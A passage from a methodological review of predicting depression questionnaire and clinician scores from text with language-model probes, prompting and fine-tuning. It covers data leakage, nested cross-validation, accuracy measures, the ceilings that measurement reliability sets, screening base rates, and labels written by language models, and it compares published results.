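Always answering "not depressed" would be right for 70% of the participants, since 133 of the 189 are below the depression threshold. The proportion among the test segments may differ, but neither model seems to have learned much that applies to new people. When the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, the fine-tuned model's vectors also identified the correct speaker out of 38 people 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance.

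A voice probably identifies a person more reliably than a transcript does, so the effect may be smaller for text. But splitting by person takes no extra effort, and researchers should do it for both voice and text.

A clinic that wants to follow its existing patients can reasonably train a probe on a patient's earlier weeks and test it on later ones, as Saeb and colleagues point out. The probe should then do better than repeating the patient's previous score. Yeh and colleagues' overlapping condition does not test this use, because each participant had only one interview and one PHQ-8 total.

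Researchers should also combine the predictions for each person's passages into one before measuring accuracy, as *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does. Otherwise, talkative participants count for more, and the test set looks larger than it is. For example, Yeh and colleagues' 714 test segments come from only 38 people.

### Choosing the layer, penalty and features

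Even when researchers split the data by person, they will overestimate how well their method works if they try many settings on the test participants and report the best result.

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good, with a true correlation of 0.50 between predicted and actual scores, and that there are 47 test participants. Chance typically moves a layer's test correlation up or down by about 0.11. If chance affected each layer independently, the highest of the 32 test correlations would average about 0.70. In practice, neighbouring layers make similar errors about the same people. If the chance errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the highest test correlation would still average about 0.60 with 47 participants and about 0.57 with 106.

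*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* compares this to testing many hypotheses and reporting only the significant one. There is also a short proof that the bias always goes in the same direction. Let μᵢ be the true error of setting i and mᵢ its measured error, which is right on average. The smallest measured error can never be larger than the measured error of any particular setting, including the one that is truly best. Therefore

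E(min mᵢ) ≤ min μᵢ

and the reported error is, on average, no higher than the lowest true error of any setting, and usually lower.

Cross-validation does not remove this bias if researchers use the same cross-validation to choose the settings and to report the result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed this with random data. Each dataset had 40 cases in two equal classes, and each case had 6,000 random numbers unrelated to its class, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new cases. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The lowest cross-validation error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one kind and in 38% for the other. A probing study with 40 people and hidden states of 5,376 numbers would run a similar risk.

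The solution is nested cross-validation, which uses one loop to choose the settings and another to measure accuracy:

1. Divide the participants into five groups, keeping all of a person's texts together.
2. Set one group aside, and choose the layer, penalty and features by cross-validation within the other four.
3. Fit the probe with those settings on all four groups and predict the scores of the people set aside.
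4. Repeat this for each of the other groups, so that everyone gets a prediction from a probe that never used their data.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual scores.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave error estimates very close to those on new data.

Every step that is fitted to participants' data, including standardising, PCA and ranking SAE features, belongs inside the cross-validation loops. Varma and Simon cite earlier studies that selected features on the full dataset and cross-validated only the remaining steps. Those studies got error rates close to zero on data with no real difference between the classes.

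The extra computation is small, because researchers extract the hidden states only once. With 32 layers, ten penalties and five groups in each loop, they fit about 8,000 ridge regressions, each of which is quick. The five rounds may choose different layers, because several layers often perform about equally well. To build the final probe, researchers repeat the selection on all participants.

Nested cross-validation is harder to apply when researchers compare entirely different methods. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns that reporting only the best of 124 classifiers makes performance look considerably better than it is. Researchers who try ridge regression, symptom directions and sparse probes should report the results of all three.

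With enough participants, a separate test set is simpler. Researchers make all their choices using the remaining data, then use the test set once. If they change the probe after a disappointing result and test again, they have used the test participants to help select the probe.

This also happens across research teams. *DepFlow* (2026) and many other studies use the official DAIC-WOZ split, so they all test on the same 47 participants. Researchers have used the dataset as a benchmark for nearly a decade, so the best published result is the best of many attempts. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes the dataset as small, noisy and prone to leakage.

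*Multi-aspect Depression Severity Assessment via Inductive Dialogue System* (2024) reports results for the development interviews because the test scores were not available. Those results are a fair test only if the development interviews did not influence the settings. A team without test scores could instead run nested cross-validation on all 142 training and development participants.

### What the accuracy measures show and hide

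Let yᵢ be the actual score of person i, ŷᵢ the predicted score, ȳ the average actual score and n the number of people tested. The two most common measures of error are

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in scale points. The RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them, so one error of 10 points raises it more than two errors of 5.

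Pearson's r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. R² compares the squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score for everyone, and negative for worse ones. The calibration slope is the slope of a regression of actual scores on predicted scores. If it is 1, people whose predicted scores differ by 5 points have actual scores that differ by 5 points on average. The AUC in this section measures how well the predictions separate people with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more from people below 10.

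Take five people with actual scores of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The table compares four invented sets of predictions.

| Predictions | Values | MAE | RMSE | r | R² | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 | – | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| Compressed | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Five points too high | 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
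| Scattered | 2, 12, 8, 10, 18 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The correlation and the AUC are perfect for both the compressed predictions and those that are 5 points too high, because compressing or shifting predictions changes neither measure. A clinic that used the second set would classify someone with mild symptoms as moderately depressed. That set also has a higher MAE than predicting the average score for everyone.

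The compressed and scattered predictions have the same MAE. The compressed ones rank everyone correctly, whereas the scattered ones rank the person who scored 6 above the person who scored 14. But the scattered predictions get the most severe case exactly right, while the compressed ones predict 14 for that person.

Some studies square Pearson's r and call the result R². For the predictions that are 5 points too high, r² is 1 and R² is 0.22, so readers need to know which one a study used.

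The AUC also treats all totals on the same side of the threshold alike, so telling a 9 from a 10 counts as much as telling a 0 from a 27. A probe will therefore have a higher AUC in a sample with many very healthy and very ill people than in a clinic where most patients score near 10.

Every study should report how well a simple guess does on the same test participants. The usual guess is the average score of the training participants, but the best single guess for the MAE is the median. Most people in a general sample have low scores, which puts the median below the average. For example, the scores 0, 1, 2, 5 and 17 have an average of 5 and a median of 2. Guessing 5 for everyone gives an MAE of 4.8, and guessing 2 gives 4.2. The DAIC-WOZ figure of 4.74 points comes from guessing the average, so a probe that only just beats it might not beat the median.

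### Why severe cases get moderate predictions

Researchers can easily correct the compressed predictions above by estimating the slope within the training data and stretching the predictions to match. However, even a probe with a perfect calibration slope will usually score severely depressed people too low.

Suppose a probe has a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.60 with actual scores. Its predictions must then vary less than the actual scores, with a standard deviation only 0.60 times as large. If the relationship is linear, the average prediction for people with an actual score of y is

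ȳ + r²(y − ȳ)

In DAIC-WOZ, where the average PHQ-8 total is 6.67, people who score 20 would get an average prediction of about 11.5 (6.67 + 0.36 × 13.33), which would indicate only moderate depression.

This happens because the probe has incomplete information, and stretching its predictions further increases the error. If scores have a standard deviation of 5.75, as in DAIC-WOZ, the probe's RMSE is 5.75 × √(1 − 0.36) = 4.6 points. Stretching its predictions until people who score 20 get 20 on average would raise the RMSE to 7.7, which is worse than the 5.75 from predicting the average for everyone.

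By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.60 lowers the RMSE by only 20% compared with guessing the average.

The calibration slope does not reveal the problem because it describes how human scores vary with predicted scores. It shows whether people with a predicted score of 12 actually score 12 on average, but a clinician may want to know how far off the predictions are for patients who actually score 20. Researchers should therefore also report the average error for each severity band, with the bands based on human scores.

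Onysk and Huys found this pattern when they asked a language model for PHQ-9 item scores instead of using a probe. The model's scores were about 1 point too high on items that participants had marked 0 and, according to their regression, about 0.7 points too low on items marked 3. Some of this error came from participants whose written answers contradicted their questionnaires. The correlations for single items, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, do not show this pattern.

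### How measurement error limits accuracy

Even a perfect probe could not match the actual scores exactly, because the scores contain errors. A person who takes the PHQ-9 twice in two days may get 11 the first time and 13 the second without any real change in the severity of their depression.

Write the questionnaire score as x = t + e, where t is the person's true score, the average over many repetitions, and e is the error on this occasion. The prediction also has an error, since the person would have written something slightly different on another day. Write it as p = s + f, where s is the person's average prediction. The reliability of each score is the share of its variance that is not error:

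R_x = var(t) / var(x)

R_p = var(s) / var(p)

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to t and s, they add nothing to the covariance, so cov(p, x) = cov(s, t). They do make both scores vary more. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

observed r = true r × √(R_p × R_x)

where the true r is the correlation between s and t. If the true r is 0.80, the reliability of the predictions is 0.80 and that of the questionnaire is 0.84, the observed correlation will be about 0.66.

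The observed correlation can be at most √R_x, which is about 0.92 for a reliability of 0.84. A probe reaches this maximum when its predictions correlate perfectly with the true scores.

A probe's predictions can correlate more strongly with questionnaire scores than the scores from a test and retest correlate with each other. Both of those scores contain error, so their correlation is √R_x × √R_x = R_x. A perfect prediction contains no error, so only the questionnaire's error lowers the correlation, and the ceiling is √R_x. When Onysk and Huys prompted a language model for item scores, the totals correlated at 0.87 with participants' PHQ-9 totals. This is above the retest reliability of 0.84 but below the ceiling of √0.84 ≈ 0.92.

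The ceiling depends on which reliability estimate one uses. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder*, retested 54 patients from a Beijing psychiatric hospital after two weeks. Ajele and Idemudia (2025), in *Charting the course of depression care*, combined eight retest studies with a total of 1,208 participants.

| Score | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
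|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 total, retest within 48 hours | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| PHQ-9 total, eight studies combined | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| PHQ-9 total, retest after two weeks | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Single PHQ-9 items, retest after two weeks | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so a retest after two days covers almost the same period as the first test, while a retest after two weeks covers a new period in which patients in treatment may have changed. Some of the apparent error in Sun and colleagues' figures is therefore real change, and the figures probably understate the ceiling for text and scores from the same day. The combined figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.90 and large differences among the eight studies.

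The relevant limit on an item's correlation is the square root of its reliability. Onysk and Huys compare their item correlations of 0.56 to 0.78 with the reliabilities themselves, 0.55 to 0.73, and conclude that their results are near the limit. The square roots are 0.74 to 0.85, so many of the items have room for improvement.

Errors in the scores also make a probe harder to train. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* reports that predictions from brain scans were on average half as accurate when a measure's reliability was 0.6 as when it was about 0.9. The formula alone accounts for a drop of only 18% in the correlation, or a third in R². Part of the remaining drop may come from fitting the model to less reliable scores.

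For clinicians' ratings, researchers usually estimate reliability from the agreement between raters. In the study of clinical notes, Li and colleagues cite earlier figures of about 0.7 to 0.8 for the Clinical Global Impression scale, similar to the agreement between their own three psychiatrists. Treating the psychiatrists' kappa of about 0.775 as a rough reliability gives a ceiling of about 0.88 for predicting one psychiatrist's rating. Averaging k raters raises the reliability from R to

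kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With three raters, the reliability is 0.91 and the ceiling is 0.95. This helps explain why GPT-4o agreed better with the average of the psychiatrists (0.85) than with single psychiatrists (0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and the prompt). But all three psychiatrists read the same notes, and they would probably have agreed less if each had interviewed the patient separately.

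A probe trained on one scale and tested on another is also limited by how well the two scales correlate. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the PHQ-9 and the 17-item HAM-D in 109 patients. A probe that reproduced those patients' PHQ-9 totals exactly would correlate at only 0.61 with the clinicians' HAM-D ratings.

### Text and questionnaire from the same day

The formula assumes that the errors in the text and in the questionnaire are unrelated. This is doubtful when people write about their symptoms and fill in the questionnaire in one session, as Onysk and Huys's participants did. Someone who has just had an argument may describe the last two weeks too darkly in both. The observed correlation then rises by

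r_e × √[(1 − R_p)(1 − R_x)]

where r_e is the correlation between the two errors. If both reliabilities are 0.84 and r_e is 0.5, this adds 0.08. The observed correlation could in principle even exceed the ceiling.

A second experiment by Onysk and Huys gives some evidence that this happens. They had 553 people listen to fictional diary entries from someone in a high or a low mood, retell them and write a continuation. Afterwards, the participants' ratings of how depressed they had felt over the past two weeks had shifted slightly towards the mood of the diary, even though the period they were rating had hardly changed during the experiment. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.048).

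To avoid errors shared by both measures, such as the effect of a passing mood, researchers could collect the text and the questionnaire two days apart. If the correlation falls below the same-day figure by more than the measures' retest reliability would explain, passing mood accounted for part of that figure.

### How precise the results are

Different test participants would have given a somewhat different result, and with small test sets the difference can be large. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation, researchers first convert it to

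z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the two limits back. The table shows the 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.60.

| Test participants | 95% interval for r = 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 47 (official DAIC-WOZ test set) | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| 106 (Onysk and Huys) | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 630 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

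With 47 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.75. This interval accounts only for chance in who was tested and does not correct for choosing the best layer on the test set.

For yes-or-no labels, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of depressed participants. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* had 45 usable DAIC-WOZ test sessions, 14 of them with depressed participants. A probe that identified 11 of those 14 people would have a sensitivity of 79%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 92%. An AUC of 0.80 on the same test set would have an interval of about 0.65 to 0.95.

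Comparing two probes is easier than these intervals suggest, because both are tested on the same people and tend to misjudge the same people. Researchers can randomly sample participants from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference in performance between the two probes. After they repeat this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the true difference. They should keep each participant's passages together, because sampling passages individually would make the interval too narrow.

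### Using a probe for screening

A clinic that screens for depression has to use the probe's score to decide whom to flag. Sensitivity is the share of people with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more whom the probe flags, and specificity is the share of people below 10 whom it does not flag. Researchers must use the training data to choose the probe's cut-off, as they would for any other setting.

Suppose both are 0.80, and the clinic screens 1,000 people of whom 10% score 10 or more.

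| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged people, or 31%, score 10 or more. The probe classifies 80% of each group correctly, but the group below 10 is nine times as large, so false flags from that group outnumber the correct flags. Among the people not flagged, 97% score below 10.

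About 30% of DAIC-WOZ participants are above the threshold. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 63% of those flagged would be true positives. A study that reports this percentage from such a sample will therefore mislead a clinic where depression is less common.

Even fewer would be diagnosed with major depression. If 35% of the 80 people correctly flagged had it, the same share as in the PHQ-9 validation study, that would be 28 people, or about one in nine of all those flagged.

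Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens next. If flagged people only fill in a questionnaire, the 180 who were flagged wrongly each lose a few minutes, but if every flagged person gets an appointment with a psychiatrist, the clinic may not be able to cope.

### Labels written by another language model

Human scores are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a language model to label texts and train a probe on those labels. This can produce a large training set quickly, but agreement with the labels shows only that the probe can reproduce the labelling model's output.

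Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, did this for distress. One language model read conversations up to various points and labelled the user's distress as none, mild or moderate and above. The researchers then trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in two other models. The best three layers of Llama-3.1-8B reached a macro-F1 of about 0.76. (F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the probe finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels.)

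The probes were also tested on Reddit posts that people had rated for distress, with the model given one fragment of a post at a time. The probe's label matched the human rating in 56.8% of cases, and the weighted kappa was only 0.277. For posts that people had rated as showing no distress, the probe agreed 17.6% of the time and predicted mild distress 55.4% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because the human raters saw the whole post. But this doesn't explain why the probe's estimates were too high, since seeing only part of a post should, if anything, make them too low.

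Star and colleagues wanted to measure the model's estimate of the user's distress, and they state that their probes do not measure the user's actual state. Poor agreement with human raters is therefore not a failure for their purpose, though it would be for a probe meant to measure depression in patients.

The direction of the error depends on which model produces the labels. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people rate 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including ones for fathers and veterans. They compared labels from several language models with ratings from members of each community. They also collected ratings from outsiders who did not know where the posts came from.

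| Who rated the posts | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3 | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

A probe trained on labels from Olmo-3 would learn to overestimate distress, and one trained on labels from Claude Opus 4 would learn to underestimate it. Testing each probe on more labels from the same model would not reveal the bias, because the errors in the predictions and the labels would be related, as they are when text and questionnaire come from the same day. The agreement between them would then be too high. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

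Labels from a language model can also be more consistent than human labels without being more accurate. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) found that a model's labels for distorted thinking were more consistent than the existing human labels and that classifiers learned them better. Three experts then judged 101 texts on which the two sets of labels disagreed, without knowing which labels came from the model. Their preferences were split nearly evenly between the two sets, and they often disagreed with one another, with pairwise kappas of 0.11 to 0.44. For example, if a model labeled every mention of a therapist as moderate distress, its labels would be consistent and easy for a classifier to learn, but wrong for many people.

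Human ratings of a text are not enough by themselves either. Aquilina and colleagues' raters judged how distressed the writer of a post seemed, but the writers never completed a questionnaire. Someone who hides their symptoms well would get a low distress rating from every reader.

When human scores are scarce, researchers can still use model-written labels to choose example texts or to initialize a probe. They can then adjust the probe using some participants' scores and test it on other participants' PHQ-9 totals or clinical ratings.

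## Accuracy compared with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler predictors

Probes on hidden states can predict depression scores better than guessing the average, and regressions on a model's text embeddings can do better than word counts. There is no good evidence that either method is more accurate than asking a language model for the score. Few studies have tested these methods on the same people, and the most direct comparison had only 47 test participants.

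### Probing, fine-tuning and prompting on the same interviews

Merzougui, Dias and colleagues made that comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*. Using the official DAIC-WOZ split, they predicted the eight PHQ-8 item scores from the transcripts and added them up.

Probing trained a small network, called a head, on top of the unchanged language model. A shallow head is close to a linear probe, while a deep head has more layers. Fine-tuning combined a shallow head with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With prompting, the model generated the scores either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the mean absolute errors in PHQ-8 points.

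| Model | Head on unchanged model | LoRA | Plain prompt | Prompt to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.86 (shallow) | 3.74 | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 3.87 (deep) | 3.84 | 3.17 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.23 (deep) | 4.00 | 4.02 | 2.89 |

Fine-tuning lowered the error by only 0.03 to 0.23 points compared with the head. For all three models, the better of the two prompts beat both trained methods, but which prompt was better depended on the model. Reasoning before answering lowered Llama's error by more than a point and raised the error of the other two. Heads on two smaller models did worse. A shallow head on Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 4.58 and a deep head on ModernBERT had an error of 5.50, compared with about 4.74 for guessing the average.

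Many of these differences could be due to chance. For Mistral's shallow head, which had an RMSE of 4.92, the standard deviation of the absolute errors, √(RMSE² − MAE²), is about 3.1 points. Dividing by √47 gives a standard error of 0.4 for the MAE, as large as the difference between Mistral's head and its plain prompt. The difference between MAEs of 3.86 and 2.89 is less likely to be chance, but 2.89 is the lowest of 15 prompted results. A plain prompt to Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest RMSE, with an MAE of 3.47.

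The heads may also have been weaker than a well-tuned ridge probe. Heads of this kind usually use the last layer, whereas Onysk and Huys got their best predictions from the middle of a Mistral model. The paper that tested the heads mentions neither a search over layers nor ridge regression. On the other hand, it reports only the best result where the researchers tried several configurations. If they chose the best configurations using the test data, the reported results overstate the heads' accuracy.

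Prompting did use some human scores, because Merzougui and colleagues adjusted the prompts on the validation interviews. They also warn that the language models may have seen parts of the dataset in training. Any of the methods may have benefited from the interviewer's questions, which can reveal who is depressed.

Onysk and Huys describe the predictions of their supervised autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B as comparable to those from prompting the same model, which was done without any human scores to learn from. *DepressLLM* (2025) likewise found that classifiers trained on sentence embeddings identified depression about as well as plain prompting. In an earlier study by Onysk and Huys, hidden states predicted suicidal thoughts less well than the person's other PHQ-9 answers did (0.499 against 0.595).

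### Rating symptoms first and then fitting a regression

In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had a language model score each DAIC-WOZ interview from 0 to 10 on 23 questions. Eight covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, five covered language (such as how negative the person sounded), and ten covered distorted thinking (such as expecting the worst without evidence).

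A linear regression fitted to 140 participants' ratings had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.91 on 46 other participants. The MAE was 2.86 on 86 interviews from E-DAIC, which uses an automatic interviewer. The eight symptom ratings alone gave an MAE of 2.97 on the first test set, so the other 15 questions reduced the error only slightly there. Ratings on topics unrelated to depression gave an MAE of 5.12.

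The result depends somewhat on how the model is prompted. When Lee and colleagues reworded the prompt, the error on the 46 participants rose from the headline figure of 2.91 to 3.22. When they allowed some randomness in the model's answers, the error ranged from 2.85 to 3.45 over ten runs, so 2.91 is towards the favourable end of the method's results.

Asking directly for a severity score gave an error of 3.51. This suggests that separate ratings help, but the regression also learned from 140 people's PHQ-8 scores, which alone can make a large difference. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of having such scores to learn from, using Reddit posts that human annotators had sorted into four levels of severity. A language model marked which depressive symptoms each post showed, and a rule turned the number of symptoms into a level. The table shows agreement with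 the human labels for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Symptom count, cut-offs chosen using 600 labelled posts | 0.526 |
| Model reasons and gives the level itself | 0.504 |
| Symptom count, cut-offs fixed in advance | 0.423 |

Counting symptoms did better only when Chen used labelled posts to choose the cut-offs. Chen also used the same 600 posts to correct the levels that the model gave in response to a simple prompt without reasoning, which raised kappa from 0.219 to 0.330. A smaller model was an exception on this dataset, because its symptom counts kept a clear advantage after both methods had used the labels.

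A probe always learns from human scores, so a fair comparison would use the same training participants to rescale the prompted scores, for example with a linear regression of actual on prompted scores. Without this step, a probe can be more accurate simply because it has learned the average score and spread in the sample. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, logistic regression beat prompting on social media posts, but only the regression had labels. Its inputs were embeddings of summaries that a language model had written, so it also relied on prompting.

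*Reading between the Lines* (2026) predicts depression and dementia ratings from clinical interviews. Plain prompting often gave the best results for depression, whereas extracting features first improved the predictions much more consistently for dementia.

### Voice diaries and word counts

The gain over simpler predictors is clearer in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, a German study by Emden, Richter and colleagues. Each week, 284 adults (128 with major depression and 156 healthy controls) recorded an answer to the question "How did you feel last week?" and completed the BDI, which runs from 0 to 63. They recorded 3,151 diaries in total.

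The researchers transcribed the recordings and turned each transcript into an embedding. They predicted the BDI score from the embedding with support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalises large weights. This is close to probing, because only the regression learns from the scores. They kept all of a person's diaries in the same cross-validation fold.

| Input to the regression | MAE | R² |
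|---|---|---|
| None (a single guess for everyone) | 6.24 | −0.01 |
| Best audio embedding | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| Word counts | 5.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B text embedding | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B and multilingual-E5 text embeddings | 4.37 | 0.41 |

The word counts alone, with more weight given to words that appear in few diaries, achieved almost two-thirds of the Qwen embedding's improvement over guessing. Emden and colleagues did not report a prompted score in this comparison, so it does not show whether prompting a model would have worked better.

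### Restricted range and the difference between patients and controls

On the patients' diaries alone, the best single predictor, multilingual-E5, reached an R² of only 0.20. Restricted range could explain this. If scores vary less among patients than in the whole sample, R² is lower even when the predictions are just as close to the actual scores.

Suppose the scores in a mixed sample have a standard deviation of 8 and the RMSE is 6.4. Then

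R² = 1 − 6.4²/8² = 0.36

If the patients' scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 and the RMSE stayed the same, R² would be

R² = 1 − 6.4²/7.2² = 0.21

But restricted range is probably not the main explanation in the German study, because the predictions also became less accurate. The MAE among patients was 6.74, higher than both the 4.65 for the Qwen embedding and the 6.24 for guessing in the full sample.

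The patients' scores probably varied more than those of the full sample. With an MAE of 6.74 and an R² of 0.20, the standard deviation of the patients' scores must be at least 6.74/√0.80, or about 7.5, because the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 9.4. The spread of the prediction errors in the full sample implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 for that sample's scores.

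A more likely explanation is that a model can raise its R² in the full sample by telling patients from healthy people. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores of 4 and 12, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 8. Predicting each person's group average gives an R² of 4²/8² = 0.25, without any information about differences in severity within either group. This advantage disappears in the patients-only analysis. The regression was also trained on fewer people there, and Emden and colleagues found that errors grew with severity.

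For a clinic that treats only depressed patients, the result for patients is therefore the relevant one. Even that result may overstate how accurately the clinic could follow patients over time. Among people with at least ten diaries, models built for each person detected increases of 3 or 5 BDI points hardly better than chance, and did only modestly better for increases of 7 points.

### Fine-tuning on conversations with a therapy app

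Fine-tuning might do better with more training data than DAIC-WOZ provides. Tieleman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B to predict PHQ-9 totals from users' conversations with Ash, an AI mental health app. Their training data included 3,111 users with PHQ-9 scores and another 2,413 whose scores they had estimated with language models. They all work for Slingshot AI, which sells Ash, and own shares in the company.

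The November 2026 version of the paper reported an MAE of 3.98, a correlation of 0.67, and an AUC of 0.88 for a total of 10 or more, all on 422 held-out users. The original version, from June, reported better results on 842 users, with an MAE of 2.6, a correlation of 0.80, and an AUC of 0.91.

In the new version, the researchers used 420 of those 842 users to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and tested the chosen checkpoint on the other 422. If they had previously chosen and tested checkpoints on the same people, the June error was too low, but this could explain only a small part of the change. The RMSE of 4.0 reported in June implies a standard error of about 0.1 points for the MAE. Picking the best of a dozen checkpoints would then lower the MAE by less than 0.2 points on average, but it rose by 1.4 in the new version.

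Chance in how the researchers split the users is not enough to explain the drop either, since the 95% interval for the new correlation is only about 0.61 to 0.72. The researchers also changed how they estimated scores for the additional training users, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Until someone explains it, the November figures are safer to use, though they may still slightly overstate accuracy because the researchers compared several variants on the 422 test users. Outsiders cannot check either version because the conversations and code are not public.

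Inaccurate questionnaire scores may account for some of the remaining error. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 training users' PHQ-9 answers with their conversations. It flagged a contradiction between the conversation and the score for 10% of all users and for 33% of those with minimal depression scores. About a quarter of the users with minimal scores had answered 0 to every item, and some may have clicked through without reading the questions. However, some of the flagged contradictions may be wrong, because a language model can read too much into a conversation.

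### Predicting clinicians' ratings

Most tests of prompting and fine-tuning against clinicians' ratings use the MADRS, which has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6. In *LLAMADRS*, a large test of prompting, Kebe, Girard and colleagues gave 25 open-weight models transcripts of 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, whom trained research assistants had rated.

Asking about each item separately and adding up the answers worked better than asking for the total. For Qwen 2.5-72B, this lowered the error from 5.53 to 3.80 points on the 60-point scale. The lowest error of any model was 3.61 points. One reason adding up item scores works better is that errors on different items partly cancel. Qwen was wrong by 0.74 points per item on average, which would total 7.4 points if all the errors went in the same direction.

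In *The MADRS Pipeline*, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an MAE of 2.96 on 251 test interviews, compared with 4.04 for GPT-4.1 with prompts modelled on those of Kebe and colleagues. Three other fine-tuned models had larger errors than GPT-4.1. RoBERTa and GPT-4.1 had almost the same rank correlations (0.867 and 0.849), and GPT-4.1 ranked patients better on most single items. RoBERTa's main advantage may be that it learned from 1,100 interviews how strictly these raters score. Rescaling GPT-4.1's totals using those 1,100 interviews would test this. Clario, which funded the study, is turning the system into a product.

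In a smaller German study, *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a BERT model to score nine MADRS items. Its average error was 0.83 points per item, compared with 1.70 from guessing the average. Only 65 of the 126 interviews came from patients. The researchers generated the other 61 to fill in rare scores and tested the model on both kinds, so the error on real patients alone could be different.

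No published study appears to have tested a probe on frozen hidden states (those of an unchanged model) against clinicians' severity ratings of patients. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians labelled which symptom a text described and did not rate patients. Weber and colleagues compared their model with an unchanged BERT, which predicted 0 for everything. They had not trained BERT's output layer, so this result does not measure the information in its hidden states.

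Researchers could compare probing with prompting on existing interviews. Kebe and colleagues plan to give qualified researchers access to de-identified transcripts and ratings. Researchers could then use the same patients to fit a ridge probe and to rescale the prompted scores. A third regression, on the hidden states and the prompted scores together, could show whether the hidden states add anything to the prompted score.

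### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main results. Unless it says otherwise, the error is the MAE for the total score.

| Study | Data | Target | Method | Test size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merzougui and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | Mistral-7B, shallow head | 47 | 3.86 |
| Merzougui and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | Mistral-7B, LoRA | 47 | 3.74 |
| Merzougui and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | Mistral-7B, plain prompt | 47 | 3.45 |
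| Merzougui and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt to reason | 47 | 2.89 |
| Lee and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | 23 ratings and regression | 46 | 2.91 |
| Emden and colleagues | German voice diaries | BDI | Qwen3-8B embedding and regression | 284, cross-validated | 4.65 |
| Tieleman and colleagues | App conversations | PHQ-9 | Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 422 | 3.98 |
| Kebe and colleagues | Inpatient interviews | MADRS | Best prompted model, items added up | 541 interviews | 3.61 |
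| *The MADRS Pipeline* | Clinical trial interviews | MADRS | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 251 interviews | 2.96 |
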